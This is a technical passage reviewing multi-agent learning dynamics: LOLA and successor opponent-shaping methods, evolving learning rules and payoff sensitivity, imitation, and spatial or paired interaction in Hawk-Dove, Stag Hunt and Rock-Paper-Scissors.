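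The split also removes the cause of LOLA's aggression. The extra push towards Hawk that a LOLA learner gets from an opponent is 36ηx × y²(1 − y)², which is zero if the opponent plays a pure strategy. If everyone plays one of the two actions 95 per cent of the time, the extra push is less than 0.08, compared with 0.59 when everyone is at the mixed equilibrium. LOLA learners in a divided population therefore behave almost like naive learners. Before the population splits, the extra push keeps Hawk play too common, which fits the finding in the 2026 version that LOLA delays cooperative outcomes in Hawk-Dove.

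When Bouteiller and colleagues mixed LOLA learners with naive learners in the early runs, they found the same proportions of Hawks and Doves in both groups. The self-play result might have suggested instead that LOLA learners would become the Hawks and naive learners the Doves.

### Rock-Paper-Scissors: three groups or one

In self-play in ordinary Rock-Paper-Scissors, a naive learner slowly spirals outwards because it moves in steps of finite size, while a LOLA learner spirals inwards to playing each move a third of the time.

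The populations as a whole also behaved differently. Naive learners at first moved erratically as they met opponents of every kind, then gradually formed three groups of similar size, one almost always playing Rock, one Paper and one Scissors. After about 4,000 steps, chance had made the groups slightly unequal. A few learners kept switching to the action that beat the largest group, until the group playing that action became the largest and the population began to cycle.

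In Rock-Paper-Scissors, LOLA learners all moved quickly to equal thirds, even when 70 per cent of the population was naive, and the naive learners joined them. A minority of LOLA learners was therefore enough to change the outcome, whereas Stag Hunt required a large majority.

The game's structure explains the LOLA learners' behaviour. One player's gain is the other's loss, so any step that helps the opponent hurts the learner by the same amount. Maximising the payoff after that step means maximising

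present payoff − η × (size of the opponent's gradient)².

The opponent's gradient measures how much the opponent can gain by adjusting its preferences. A LOLA learner therefore tries to minimize this gain, which is zero when the learner plays all three actions equally often.

This explains less about the naive learners. Once the average is at equal thirds, all three actions have the same expected payoff, so naive learners have no reason to change, even if they still differ from one another. In the simulation they nevertheless joined the others closely, which may depend on how similar they were at the start. If the opponent's strategy is nearly pure, its gradient is close to zero whatever the learner does, so LOLA learners should have much less influence if they join a naive population after it has formed its three groups.

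Bouteiller and colleagues conclude that naive learning sustains diversity in this game and that LOLA reduces it. Much of that diversity arises because the softmax slows learning near pure policies. Without that slowdown, naive learners could leave their groups much sooner.

### How much depends on the design

In every run, the population's average policy ended up near a Nash equilibrium, even where self-play did not. Bouteiller and colleagues think this happened only because learners were paired at random. If the same two learners always met in Hawk-Dove, one would become a Hawk and the other a Dove. The average probability of playing Hawk would then be one half whatever the cost of fighting, C, and would match the mixed equilibrium only if C were 4.

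This explanation is enough for naive learners. A learner's payoff depends on its opponents only through their average policy, so the pushes cancel out when that average is at equilibrium. For LOLA learners, the opponents' policies must also be nearly pure, because otherwise the shaping term keeps pushing the learners towards Hawk. The LOLA learners' return to equilibrium therefore depends on softmax as well as random pairing.

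If learners adjusted the probability of an action directly instead of adjusting preferences, the factor 2y²(1 − y)² would disappear from the predicted step. With η = 1, LOLA's threshold in Stag Hunt would be about 0.34 instead of 0.47. In Hawk-Dove, the push in self-play would be 1 + 15x, which is positive everywhere, so LOLA learners would end up always playing Hawk. LOLA's effects would have the same signs as before but very different sizes.

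*Proximal Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, which introduced a variant called POLA, reports a similar problem in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where LOLA learns to reciprocate cooperation if the policy is a simple table of probabilities but often learns to defect unconditionally if the policy is a neural network. Both kinds of policy can produce the same behaviour, so the difference comes from how changes in the parameters affect behaviour.

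Random pairing also undermines the reasoning behind LOLA. A LOLA learner changes its behaviour to influence its opponent's next step, but its chance of meeting the same opponent in the next round is 1 in 199,999, so almost all the benefit goes to other learners. Bouteiller and colleagues interpret the opponent as a representative sample of the population and of the direction in which the population is moving. This makes sense if everyone is changing in a similar way, but one learner among 200,000 has almost no influence on that direction.

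In Stag Hunt, a stag hunter earns less than a hare hunter until stag hunting passes 56 per cent, so LOLA learners that move towards Stag before then earn less than naive learners that don't. Their lower earnings don't change how many learners use LOLA, because no learner in the study copies another's rule or takes its place. The simulations therefore show how a fixed number of LOLA learners affects a population, but not whether LOLA learners would become more or less common.

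The learners in the population study have no memory, so they can't reward or punish anyone for past moves. Their stag hunting comes entirely from each learner's prediction of how its opponent will adjust, not from reciprocity. Foerster and colleagues, by contrast, designed LOLA for repeated games, where a policy can depend on what both players did in the previous round. In their repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, naive learners mostly ended up defecting, while pairs of LOLA learners learned tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move.

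### Wrong assumptions about the opponent

A LOLA learner assumes that its opponent is naive, which is false if the opponent also uses LOLA. Letcher had suggested that this mistake caused the arrogant behaviour. Willi and colleagues tested the idea with COLA, a method that trains two update rules together until each correctly predicts the other's step.

Correct predictions made learning more stable. In Matching Pennies, COLA settled at high look-ahead rates where LOLA mostly did not. But Willi and colleagues proved that in the tandem game, even learners with correct predictions can move away from a stable outcome. In one of their solutions with a learning rate of 1, both riders change their effort by −4 at a point where neither can gain by changing. Trying to shape an opponent can therefore cause overreach even without the mistaken assumption.

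LOLA's approximation can also affect the outcome. Willi and colleagues tested several methods in a one-round game of Chicken in which each driver loses 100 in a crash, while a driver who swerves alone loses 1 and the other gains 1. At high look-ahead rates, drivers using standard LOLA or SOS crashed, while those using COLA or LOLA without the approximation swerved. Letcher and colleagues had proposed SOS to make LOLA more stable by weakening the shaping term, especially near points where naive learners would stop.

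Bouteiller and colleagues use the standard approximation, but it doesn't explain their Hawk-Dove result. For their payoffs and η = 1, a LOLA learner that calculated the exact effect of the opponent's step would settle at about 73 per cent Hawk in self-play, slightly more than with the approximation. The approximation evidently makes a larger difference when the penalty for a crash is fifty times as large as in their game.

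### Newer tests of LOLA and its successors

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) lists three limits of LOLA. LOLA requires the opponent's learning rule, relies on second derivatives that are hard to estimate from a limited number of games, and accounts for only the opponent's next step. The simulations with 200,000 learners avoid the second problem because every learner calculates its updates exactly from its opponent's true policy. Updates estimated from a single round would be much noisier, and the study doesn't show whether LOLA would keep its advantage in Stag Hunt with that noise.

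Newer methods are designed to remove these limits. M-FOS and SHAPER train over many complete learning histories to learn how to influence an opponent in the long run. *LOQA* (2024) and Advantage Alignment use estimates of how much each action is worth to the opponent. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) describes Advantage Alignment as suitable for complicated settings with more than two learners. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) treats LOLA as part of a wider family of methods, in which a learner can influence an opponent's beliefs instead of its parameters. Beliefs are easier to work with if they follow a simple, known updating rule.

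*Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares these methods on games including repeated versions of Stag Hunt and Chicken. Each method learned over 50 matches of 20 rounds. Players kept the same opponent throughout and could react to the previous round. The table shows each method's score against a copy of itself, on a scale where the worst method in the tournament scores 0 and the best scores 1.

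| Method | Stag Hunt | Chicken |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| LOLA, estimating the opponent's policy | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| POLA, estimating the opponent's policy | 0.78 | 0.08 |
| M-FOS | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| SHAPER | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| DUOS | 0.88 | 1.00 |

LOLA did better than naive learning in Stag Hunt and worse in Chicken. Bouteiller and colleagues found the same pattern, both in self-play and against the other methods in the tournament. The agreement is useful evidence because their players had memory and kept the same opponent, unlike the 200,000 learners.

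Apart from DUOS, the methods that did best in Stag Hunt did worst in Chicken. Lee and colleagues suspect that M-FOS and SHAPER learned mainly to exploit opponents because they had trained only against naive learners. Both tend to drive straight ahead in Chicken, which works if the other driver gives way but leads to a crash when they play against a copy of themselves.

DUOS, Lee and colleagues' own method, did well in both Stag Hunt and Chicken without further training. It uses an update rule that a neural network learned from the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, rather than a formula designed by hand. Its training opponents included naive learners and copies of itself. Training against copies may have helped it avoid the mutual aggression of the other methods, but it doesn't solve the problem of a stubborn opponent. In the Chicken tournament, DUOS mostly crashed when it met M-FOS or SHAPER,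 because none of the three would give way.

Lee and colleagues also checked whether they could reproduce each method's published results before including it. They could not do so for LOQA and Advantage Alignment, two of the more recent attempts to make opponent shaping practical, so they left both out. Both methods therefore remain untested in these two games.

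## When the learning rule itself evolves

In the simulations with 200,000 learners, every learner kept the same learning rule throughout, even when it earned little by using it. Animals partly inherit the way they learn, so rules whose users earn more should become more common over generations. Within a lifetime, individuals adjust their policies but keep the same learning rule.

### Which rule resists invasion?

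In 1981 the biologist C. B. Harley asked which learning rule would be evolutionarily stable. He concluded that such a rule must lead its users to the ESS of the game they are playing. In Hawk-Dove, they would have to end up playing Hawk with probability V/C.

Harley's paper also introduced the relative payoff sum. This rule keeps a running total of the payoffs from each action, gradually discounts old ones, and chooses each action in proportion to its total. If the totals are 6 for Hawk and 4 for Dove, the animal plays Hawk 60 per cent of the time. If it then earns 2 by playing Hawk and discounts the old totals by a tenth, the totals become 7.4 and 3.6, and the probability of Hawk rises to 67 per cent.

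Whether one learning rule can invade another depends on the payoff each gets when they meet, which depends on a long series of random choices. Biologists mostly relied on simulations. In *On learning dynamics underlying the evolution of learning rules*, Dridi and Lehmann (2014) borrowed a method of approximation from game theorists. They describe each rule by its parameter values within the experience-weighted attraction family and treat those values as inherited. As an animal gains experience, each new payoff changes its behaviour less, so differential equations can approximate the learning process and show where it leads. One can then calculate each rule's payoff there and check whether a rare rule does better than the common one.

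In Dridi and Lehmann's model, the game changes at random during an animal's life, because learning has little advantage over an inherited action if conditions never change. They applied the method to a foraging game in which some animals search for food and others take a share of what the searchers find. The effect of exploration in this game depended on the other inherited features of the learning rule, in ways that are hard to guess.

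### Learners who overvalue winning

Harley treated the behaviour of everyone else as a fixed average to which the learner adapts. In a small group the others are adapting too, and McNamara, Dall and colleagues (2024) show why this matters with an example in *The evolutionary consequences of learning under competition*. Five individuals repeatedly choose between two actions, and each earns 1 for every other member who chooses the opposite action. If all five choose at random, each earns 2 on average. If one of them always chooses the second action, the other four learn to choose it only a third of the time, at which point both actions earn them 2. The individual that doesn't learn earns 4 × ⅔, or 2.67. Such an individual can therefore invade a population that uses a rule for learning the ESS.

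In Hawk-Dove, a player who never adjusts can gain by always playing Hawk but loses by always playing Dove. Suppose V = 2, C = 4 and one member of a group of ten always plays Hawk. The other nine adjust until Hawk and Dove give them the same payoff, which means playing Hawk about 44 per cent of the time. Their average payoff is then 0.5, while the constant Hawk's is 0.69. A constant Dove would lead the others to play Hawk 56 per cent of the time and would average only 0.44. In a group of 100, the constant Hawk's payoff would fall to 0.52. Harley's conclusion is a fair approximation for large populations of strangers, but it fails for small groups that stay together.

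An animal that misjudges its payoffs can get some of the benefit of stubbornness while still learning. McNamara and colleagues let each individual inherit a bias α, which makes it learn as if the prize were worth Ve^(−α) and an injury took away Ce^α. If α is negative, the animal overvalues winning and plays Hawk more often. McNamara, Houston and Leimar had already studied such biases in *Learning, exploitation and bias in games* (2021). They found that selection favours overvaluing the payoffs of the action that is worse for others, which in Hawk-Dove is Hawk. This lowers the group's average payoff. If everyone had a bias of −0.1, Hawk and Dove would seem equally good when 61 per cent of moves were Hawk, and the average payoff would be about 0.25 instead of 0.5.

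The 2024 study found that the bias in Hawk-Dove evolves towards a stable level under two reinforcement rules. In the foraging game, mutants on either side of that level did better than the rest, so selection could split the population into types that value the two actions differently. Hawk-Dove showed only very weak signs of such a split.

The result for fighting ability was clearer. Without learning, it evolved to a single best level, but with learning, worse fighters could invade. The simulated population ended up with a distinct group of very poor fighters who soon learned not to play Hawk. This result applies only where poor fighters have an advantage outside the game, as McNamara and colleagues assume.

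### Evolving payoff sensitivity

Learners also inherit how strongly they respond to payoffs. Couto, Santos and Hilbe (2026), in *Evolution of noisy learning in games*, found that selection often does not favour a stronger response, even when greater sensitivity carries no fitness penalty and makes a learner better at telling good actions from bad.

In their model, two players play the same game over many rounds. In each round, one of them, chosen at random, compares its payoff π with the payoff π′ that its other action would have earned against the same move. It switches with probability

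1/(1 + e^(−β(π′ − π))),

where β is its payoff sensitivity. At β = 0 it tosses a coin. At a very high β it switches only if the other action is better.

If both players have the same sensitivity, a short formula gives the share of rounds that they spend in each outcome. Count Dove and Stag as cooperating, and Hawk and Hare as defecting. Let a be the gain from cooperating instead of defecting when the other player cooperates, and b the gain from defecting instead of cooperating when the other defects. Mutual cooperation, the two mixed outcomes and mutual defection then occur in the proportions

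e^(aβ) : 1 : 1 : e^(bβ).

At β = 0, all four pairs of actions are equally common. As β grows, the signs of a and b determine the outcome. In Hawk-Dove both are negative, so one player ends up playing Hawk and the other Dove. In the Prisoner's Dilemma only b is positive, and both players defect. In Stag Hunt both are positive, and the larger one determines which action both players settle on, the risk-dominant one.

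#### Why the noisier player can earn more

Couto and colleagues' main example is a snowdrift game, which has the structure of Hawk-Dove. Two Doves earn 1 each and two Hawks earn nothing. When a Hawk meets a Dove, the Hawk earns 1.5 and the Dove 0.1, so a is −0.5 and b is −0.1. At a sensitivity of 2, the four outcomes occur in the proportions 0.37 : 1 : 1 : 0.82. The players are therefore at one of the two equilibria, with one Hawk and one Dove, in 63 per cent of rounds, compared with 91 per cent at a sensitivity of 16.

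Sharper learning therefore helps the pair. But when a learner with sensitivity 2 meets one with sensitivity 16, the noisier learner, with sensitivity 2, does better. These are the long-run average payoffs for each pairing.

| Payoff to | Against a noisy learner (β = 2) | Against a sharp learner (β = 16) |
|---|---|---|
| **Noisy learner** | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| **Sharp learner** | 0.63 | 0.73 |

Suppose the noisy player is the Dove and the sharp player is the Hawk. The noisy player would lose only 0.1 by switching to Hawk, so it makes this mistake 45 per cent of the time when it reconsiders. A sharp player in the same position would do so 17 per cent of the time. After the switch, both are Hawks and earn nothing. If the sharp player is the next to reconsider, it backs down with a probability of 83 per cent, which leaves the noisy player as the only Hawk. The noisy player gives up this better position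 less readily, because it would lose 0.5 by switching back to Dove. Over the long run, the noisy player is the only Hawk in 42 per cent of rounds and the sharp player in 35 per cent.

The Max Planck Society's *When noisy decision-making becomes a strategic advantage* compares this to a shared office kitchen, where people who care less about the mess leave the cleaning to those who care more. The comparison is only partly right, because the noisy player in the model values its payoffs as much as the others do but responds to them less reliably.

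Couto and colleagues simulated a large population in which players meet at random and reproduce according to their average payoffs. Offspring inherit their parent's sensitivity, occasionally with a small mutation. Sensitivity starts at zero and rises at first, because more sensitive players get higher payoffs against noisy opponents. In the snowdrift example it stops at 5.58, where neither a less sensitive nor a more sensitive mutant can invade. This value depends on the units of payoff, so doubling every payoff would halve it.

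Sensitivity stops rising in every snowdrift game where a wrong move reduces a player's payoff less in the worse position than in the better one. With the usual Hawk-Dove payoffs, a Dove that wrongly attacks a Hawk loses (C − V)/2, and a Hawk that wrongly gives way to a Dove loses V/2. The first loss is smaller if V is more than half of C, which means Hawks are the majority at the stable mix. If V is less than half of C, noise makes a player abandon its winning position more often than its losing one, and selection keeps raising sensitivity.

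#### A split in Stag Hunt

In Couto and colleagues' Stag Hunt example, the population instead splits into two groups. Sensitivity first rises to 3.01, where mutants with either lower or higher sensitivity do better than the rest. One group ends up choosing almost at random, and the other nearly always makes the best reply.

In the Stag Hunt with s = 1.8, Hare is risk-dominant. Two learners with a sensitivity of 3 both hunt stag in 33 per cent of rounds and both hunt hare in 61 per cent, and they earn 1.24 on average. At a sensitivity of 10, they both hunt stag in 12 per cent of rounds and both hunt hare in 88 per cent, and their average payoff falls to 1.10. Two learners with extremely high sensitivity hunt hare almost all the time and earn 1.

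If one player chooses at random and the other, a "sharp" player, always makes the best reply, they both hunt stag in 37.5 per cent of rounds, because the sharp player follows whenever the random one tries it. Each earns about 1.18, which is more than sharp players earn with each other and more than the 0.95 that random players earn with each other. Each type can therefore invade a population of the other, and neither can eliminate the other. If Stag is risk-dominant, sharper learners hunt stag more often, and Couto and colleagues found no split.

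*Inefficient Learning Leads to Efficient Coordination* (2026), a simulation study of the repeated Stag Hunt, also reports that two players who don't know the payoffs reach the better outcome when they learn slowly and tend to make mistakes. This seems to contradict the result for large populations of Q-learners, in which exploration destroyed stag hunting. But in a pair, the partner sees each random move and can respond to it, while in a large population such moves are averaged together and only make Stag less reliable.

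The payoffs for the sharpest learners are seriously in doubt, because they are averages over a practically endless series of rounds and lives are finite. With s = 1.8 and a sensitivity of 10, a stag hunter whose partner also hunts stag switches to Hare only once in about 3,000 opportunities, so two such players who began with Stag might well hunt it all their lives. At a sensitivity of 3, the switch happens once in 12 opportunities, so this problem hardly affects the point at which the population splits.

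#### The Prisoner's Dilemma, other payoffs and other rules

In most Prisoner's Dilemmas, sensitivity rises without limit. If defecting always gains a player exactly 1, for example, neither player's behaviour affects the other's incentives, so noise brings no strategic benefit. The more sensitive player defects more often and earns more, but as sensitivity rises across the population, everyone earns less. If two cooperators earn 3 each, two defectors earn 2 each, and a defector earns 4 against a cooperator's 1, the average payoff is 2.5 when everyone chooses at random and 2.1 when everyone has a sensitivity of 2.

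The exceptions are games in which defecting against a cooperator gains little. Suppose that defecting gains only 0.1 against a cooperator but 1 against a defector. When a partner with a sensitivity of 2 reconsiders its move, it will cooperate 45 per cent of the time if the other player is cooperating and 12 per cent of the time if not. Occasional cooperation then gives up a little payoff but can gain at least as much back by keeping the partner cooperative. A noisy learner gets this benefit by accident, without calculating it as an opponent-aware learner would.

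Couto and colleagues mapped the results over a wide range of two-action games. They found that sensitivity can settle at a finite value even in a few games where cooperating is always best for the individual. In those games, it settles if the population starts with low sensitivity but keeps increasing if the population starts with high sensitivity. All three patterns (endless increase, a stable finite value and an outcome that depends on the starting sensitivity) also appeared in three-player games about contributing to a shared benefit, and in a repeated game where players choose between tit-for-tat and always defecting.

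The choice of learning rule matters more. Couto and colleagues repeated the analysis with a noisy form of fictitious play, two kinds of reinforcement learning, and a rule that also uses forgone payoffs. The maps of which mutants can invade differed considerably between rules. Still, under every rule some games led to a finite sensitivity, most often Hawk-Dove and Stag Hunt games. Noise is therefore fairly generally advantageous in games with two equilibria, but predicting what happens in a particular game would require knowing how its players learn.

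### Copying that is hard to exploit

A learning rule that stubborn or noisy opponents can exploit seems unlikely to last. Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2012), in *Unbeatable imitation*, asked how badly an opponent could exploit one of the simplest rules, "imitate if better". An imitator copies its opponent's last action if the opponent earned strictly more in the previous round, and otherwise repeats its own. The paper proves that even an opponent that knows the rule, predicts every move and plans as far ahead as it likes can build up an unlimited lead over an imitator only if the game has a Rock-Paper-Scissors structure.

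The proof depends on the difference between the two players' payoffs. One action beats another if it earns more when the two meet. Each time the opponent gets ahead, the imitator adopts the winning action, so the opponent needs an action that beats that one to get ahead again. Because the game has a limited number of actions, an endless series of wins must eventually form a cycle. Without such a cycle, the imitator eventually reaches an action that the opponent cannot beat.

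In Hawk-Dove, an imitator that starts as a Dove falls behind by V once, then always plays Hawk. In Stag Hunt, an imitator that starts with Stag falls behind by 1 once, then always hunts hare. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, the opponent can keep beating the imitator by cycling from Paper to Scissors to Rock and back to Paper, gaining w + l in every round. Such a cycle needs at least three actions, so an imitator is safe from this kind of repeated loss in every symmetric two-action game.

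An imitator can be safe in this sense and still earn little. After a single betrayal in Stag Hunt, it never hunts stag again, even if its partner would like to, so both may earn 1 a round instead of s. Natural selection in a large population depends on how an individual's earnings compare with everyone's, not just with its current opponent's. The theorem therefore rules out one way imitators could fail, but does not show that imitation would evolve.

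*Beatable Imitation in Symmetric Games with Perturbed Payoffs* (Tsakas, 2014) showed that in some games even tiny random variations in payoffs remove the imitator's protection. In one such game, with actions L, M and H, H beats L and all other pairs of actions tie. Normally an imitator that has reached H stays there. But with random variations, an opponent playing M will sometimes earn slightly more than the imitator, which then switches to M. The opponent can lure it from M to L in the same way, beat it with H, and start again. This depends on ties between different actions. Hawk-Dove and Stag Hunt have no such ties, so small variations in payoffs leave the imitator safe in both.

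When copying rules evolve, they may come to give more weight to a player's own payoff than to a neighbour's. *Simultaneous Evolution of Learning Rules and Strategies* (Kirchkamp, 1996) simulated 2,500 players on a grid, who played a changing series of two-action games with their neighbours. Each player's rule set how far its own payoff and a neighbour's payoff affected the chance of copying that neighbour. The share of rules that gave more weight to the player's own payoff rose from half at the start to 72 per cent in the long run. Even so, the players behaved in the games much as they would under rules that weigh both payoffs equally. Players chose new rules by analysing how well their neighbours' rules had done, so the result is better evidence about people who reconsider their habits than about inherited rules.

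### Learning and reproduction at the same time

Harley's question and the model of evolving sensitivity both assume that learning finishes before selection acts. Perepelitsa (2021), in *A Model of Cultural Evolution in the Context of Strategic Conflict*, drops this assumption. Players learn by fictitious play, but they also reproduce at a rate that depends on their payoffs and pass on their tallies of past moves to their offspring. Everyone has the same learning rule, and only the inherited knowledge evolves.

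Let f be the density of players with a particular tally. It changes according to

∂f/∂t = −λ∇·(xf) + ρ(u − ū)f,

where x is the list of current action shares, u is the payoff to a player with that tally, and ū is the average payoff. The first term describes learning, which moves everyone's tally in the direction of current behaviour at the rate λ. The second describes reproduction at the rate ρ. If λ is zero, the model reduces to the replicator equation. If ρ is zero, only fictitious play remains.

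Perepelitsa's main example adds Retaliator to Hawk-Dove.

| Payoff to | Against Retaliator | Against Dove | Against Hawk |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Retaliator** | 1 | 1.1 | −1 |
| **Dove** | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| **Hawk** | −1 | 2 | −1 |

This game has two ESSs, Retaliator and an even mix of Hawk and Dove. The population starts with 30 per cent playing Hawk, 20 per cent Dove and 50 per cent Retaliator. It ends up all Retaliator when ρ is five times λ, but at the mix of Hawk and Dove when ρ is only three times λ.

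The outcome depends on how fast the population reproduces relative to how fast the Retaliators learn. Retaliator is a better reply than Dove only if fewer than one opponent in eleven is a Hawk. The Retaliators' inherited tallies contain 5 per cent Hawks, but 30 per cent of the players they meet are Hawks, so the Hawk share of their tallies rises. The Hawks earn −0.4, far below the average of 0.22, so their numbers fall. If reproduction is fast enough, the Hawks have nearly gone before their share of the Retaliators' tallies reaches one in eleven. Retaliators then do better than Doves and take over. If learning is faster, the Retaliators switch to Dove while Hawks are still common, and the surviving Hawks recover because their opponents give way.

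Best-response learning can therefore lead the population away from Retaliator, but not towards it. Every starting point that leads to the mix of Hawk and Dove under the replicator equation also leads there under best-response learning, and some starting points lead there only under best-response learning. This holds for this payoff table, in which Retaliators and Doves earn almost the same against each other. Perepelitsa gives no general rule for other games.

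In Rock-Paper-Scissors, learning and reproduction together can produce an outcome that neither would reach alone. Perepelitsa let the population grow while the total number of meetings stayed constant, so each player had fewer chances to learn over time. At the start, 72 per cent of players chose Paper, 25 per cent Scissors and 3 per cent Rock. The Rock players soon noticed how common Paper was and changed to Scissors. Scissors players then earned more than Paper players and left more offspring, until almost everyone played Scissors. Rock beats Scissors, but by then learning had become so slow that no player's tally of opponents' moves ever contained enough Scissors to make Rock the best reply.

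## Who meets whom: networks, space and lasting pairs

In most of the populations described so far, anyone could meet anyone. But animals and people mostly deal with the same few others, and this can change how common each action is and which action takes over.

### Pairs that never separate

The simplest change is to divide a Hawk-Dove population into pairs that always play each other. Suppose two partners play Hawk with probabilities x and y, and both learn by Cross's rule with small steps. The logarithm of a partner's odds of playing Hawk then changes in proportion to Hawk's advantage, which depends only on what the other partner does. It is (V − Cy)/2 for the first partner and (V − Cx)/2 for the second. The gap between the two logarithms therefore changes in proportion to

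C(x − y)/2.

If x is larger than y, the gap grows until the first partner always plays Hawk and the second always plays Dove, just as the buyers and sellers specialised.

When V = 2 and C = 8, Hawk is the better action as long as the other partner plays it less than 25 per cent of the time. If one partner starts by playing Hawk 10 per cent of the time and the other 15 per cent, both become more aggressive at first. The partner who started at 15 per cent passes 25 per cent first. From then on the other does better by playing Hawk less often, and ends up as the Dove.

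Every pair ends with one Hawk and one Dove, so half the population plays Hawk whatever V/C is. With random meetings, only a quarter would play Hawk in this example.

The pairs need not be isolated. If players meet their partners in a share m of rounds and random strangers in the rest, the split into one Hawk and one Dove lasts as long as m is greater than the difference between 2V/C and 1. When V/C is a quarter, partners must meet in more than half of rounds. If they meet less often, some pairs consist of two Doves, and the average share of Hawks lies between V/C and one half.

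In Stag Hunt, lasting pairs can keep a population divided between Stag and Hare indefinitely, because each pair settles on one action independently of the others.

### Hawk-Dove on a lattice

Populations in which everyone has a few fixed neighbours fall between lasting pairs and random meetings. Christoph Hauert and Michael Doebeli studied such a population in 2004, using the snowdrift version of Hawk-Dove. Their players sat on a lattice and played only against adjacent players. Two Doves got 1 each and two Hawks got nothing. When a Hawk met a Dove, the Hawk got 1 + r and the Dove 1 − r. These are the usual Hawk-Dove payoffs on a different scale, with r equal to V/C, so the proportion of Hawks in a well-mixed population would settle at r.

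In the lattice model described in Hauert's online tutorial EvoLudo, neighbours compete to take over each site. A neighbour can succeed only if its payoff is higher than the occupant's, and its chance of success is proportional to the difference. In a well-mixed population, this rule produces the replicator equation. Doves did better on the lattice than in a well-mixed population when r was low, but worse at medium and high values, and above a certain value they died out. This was surprising because local interaction was known to help cooperators in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where they survive by forming compact clusters.

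The arithmetic for r = 0.6 and eight neighbours shows why Doves have trouble forming such clusters.

| Position | Payoff to the Dove | Payoff to an adjacent Hawk |
|---|---|---|
| Straight edge between a block of Doves and a block of Hawks | 6.2 | 4.8 |
| Single Dove among Hawks | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| Tip of a line of Doves one site wide | 3.8 | 1.6 (Hawk directly ahead) |
| Side of the same line | 4.4 | 4.8 |

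Doves can advance at random places along a straight edge, which makes the edge ragged. Thin branches of Doves grow at their tips because a Dove does fairly well among Hawks. Hawks then invade the branches from the sides, and a Hawk in a notch with six Dove neighbours earns 9.6, more than any Dove can. Taylor and Day (2004), in *Cooperate with thy neighbour?*, describe the result as fingers of cooperators exposed to exploitation.

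Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2008), in *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation*, objected that the payoffs alone cannot explain the difference from the Prisoner's Dilemma, because they change smoothly from one game to the other. The best-known earlier studies used a different learning rule, in which players always copy the neighbour with the highest payoff. Under that rule, lattices where each player has eight neighbours help Doves in Hawk-Dove as well. In the example above, every Hawk along the straight edge would switch at once, so the edge would stay straight. The harmful effect of space, which EvoLudo calls "very robust", persists when the shape of the lattice or the timing of updates changes, but not when the learning rule changes in this way.

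Best response gives a third pattern. In *Spatial snowdrift game with myopic agents*, Sysi-Aho, Saramäki and colleagues simulated 10,000 players who switched actions when the other action would give a higher payoff against their neighbours' current actions. With eight neighbours, about 30 per cent played Hawk at r = 0.2 and about 70 per cent at r = 0.8. Both shares are closer to one half than in a mixed population, as also happens in lasting pairs. Doves survived at every value of r. The lattice therefore has no single effect on Hawk-Dove.

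People may also change how they learn. Kamphorst and van der Laan (2006), in *Learning in a Local Interaction Hawk-Dove Game*, let 900 players choose between copying the most successful neighbour and replying to the opponent's last action. Each rule did better when fewer players used it, so both survived. In a typical simulation with local interaction, about 71 per cent of moves were Hawk, compared with 89 per cent when anyone could meet and observe anyone. Both figures are above the mixed equilibrium, which is always one half Hawk with their payoffs.

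### Stag Hunt on a ring

Rare mistakes can move a Stag Hunt population to the risk-dominant action much faster when players have only a few neighbours, as Ellison showed.

Ten players stand in a ring, so the first and last are also neighbours, and s is 1.8. Each round, everyone plays both neighbours and chooses the best reply to what those neighbours did in the previous round. Hunting stag with one stag-hunting neighbour earns 1.8 in total, while hunting hare always earns 2, so one hare-hunting neighbour is enough to make a player hunt hare. Suppose everyone hunts stag (S) until two adjacent players switch to hare (H) by mistake.

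| Round | The ring, written as a row |
|---|---|
| 0 | S S S S H H S S S S |
| 1 | S S S H H H H S S S |
| 2 | S S H H H H H H S S |
| 3 | S H H H H H H H H S |
| 4 | H H H H H H H H H H |

The two players who made the mistake keep hunting hare because they are neighbours. The stag hunters next to the hare hunters then switch to hare one after another, although nobody else makes a mistake.

In a ring of 100 players who each make a mistake 1 per cent of the time, two adjacent players make one in the same round about once every 100 rounds. Hare then takes over in roughly another 49 rounds. The expected wait in a well-mixed population of the same size was about 3 × 10⁶¹ rounds. Going back to Stag is much harder because a player hunts stag only if both neighbours do, so the return requires at least 50 well-placed mistakes.

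*Coordination Games and Local Interactions* (Weidenholzer, 2010) explains that the number of mistakes needed to start the spread does not depend on population size. This largely answers the objection that the long-run prediction comes true too slowly to matter. It also makes the prediction less sensitive to differences in how often people make mistakes at each equilibrium. With more than two actions, however, a ring and a well-mixed population can end up with different actions.

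Copying can reverse the result even when players have only two actions. Suppose each player in a long ring has four neighbours, two on each side, and four adjacent players hunt stag while everyone else hunts hare. The two stag hunters in the middle earn 5.4, the two at the ends earn 3.6, and every hare hunter earns 4. Under best response, the end players switch to Hare and the cluster disappears. If players instead copy their most successful neighbour, the hare hunters just outside the cluster switch to Stag because they have a stag-hunting neighbour who earns 5.4, and Stag spreads.

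This helps reconcile Ellison's result with the simulations of Roca and colleagues, in which lattices helped stag hunters under every rule tested, all of which involved copying. The effect was large only where a player's neighbours were often neighbours of each other, and it was much weaker under a rule that also let players copy someone who had done worse.

Players who can choose where to play may also reach the better outcome under best response. Weidenholzer describes models in which people, rather than adopt the risk-dominant action, leave a place where others choose it. Places with the better convention then attract everyone who can move. If some people cannot move, both conventions can survive.

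*Coordination and local interaction* (1998) tested two arrangements of players in a three-player game with the same conflict between payoff and risk as the Stag Hunt. People in fixed groups quickly settled on the payoff-dominant outcome, while those playing with their neighbours around a circle eventually settled on the risk-dominant one. This agrees with Ellison's prediction, but the shape of the network may not be the only cause, because members of a fixed group also know that their choices will influence the same people later.

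### Why a mixed Rock-Paper-Scissors population loses two types

When wins and losses are equal, the replicator equation keeps Rock, Paper and Scissors cycling forever. In a finite population, each chance birth, death or change of action can move the population to a slightly larger or smaller loop, and nothing brings it back. Reichenbach, Mobilia and Frey (2006), in *Coexistence versus extinction in the stochastic cyclic Lotka-Volterra model*, showed that this drift eventually eliminates two of the three types. The first disappears when the population reaches the edge of the triangle of possible states, and whichever of the remaining two beats the other then normally takes over.

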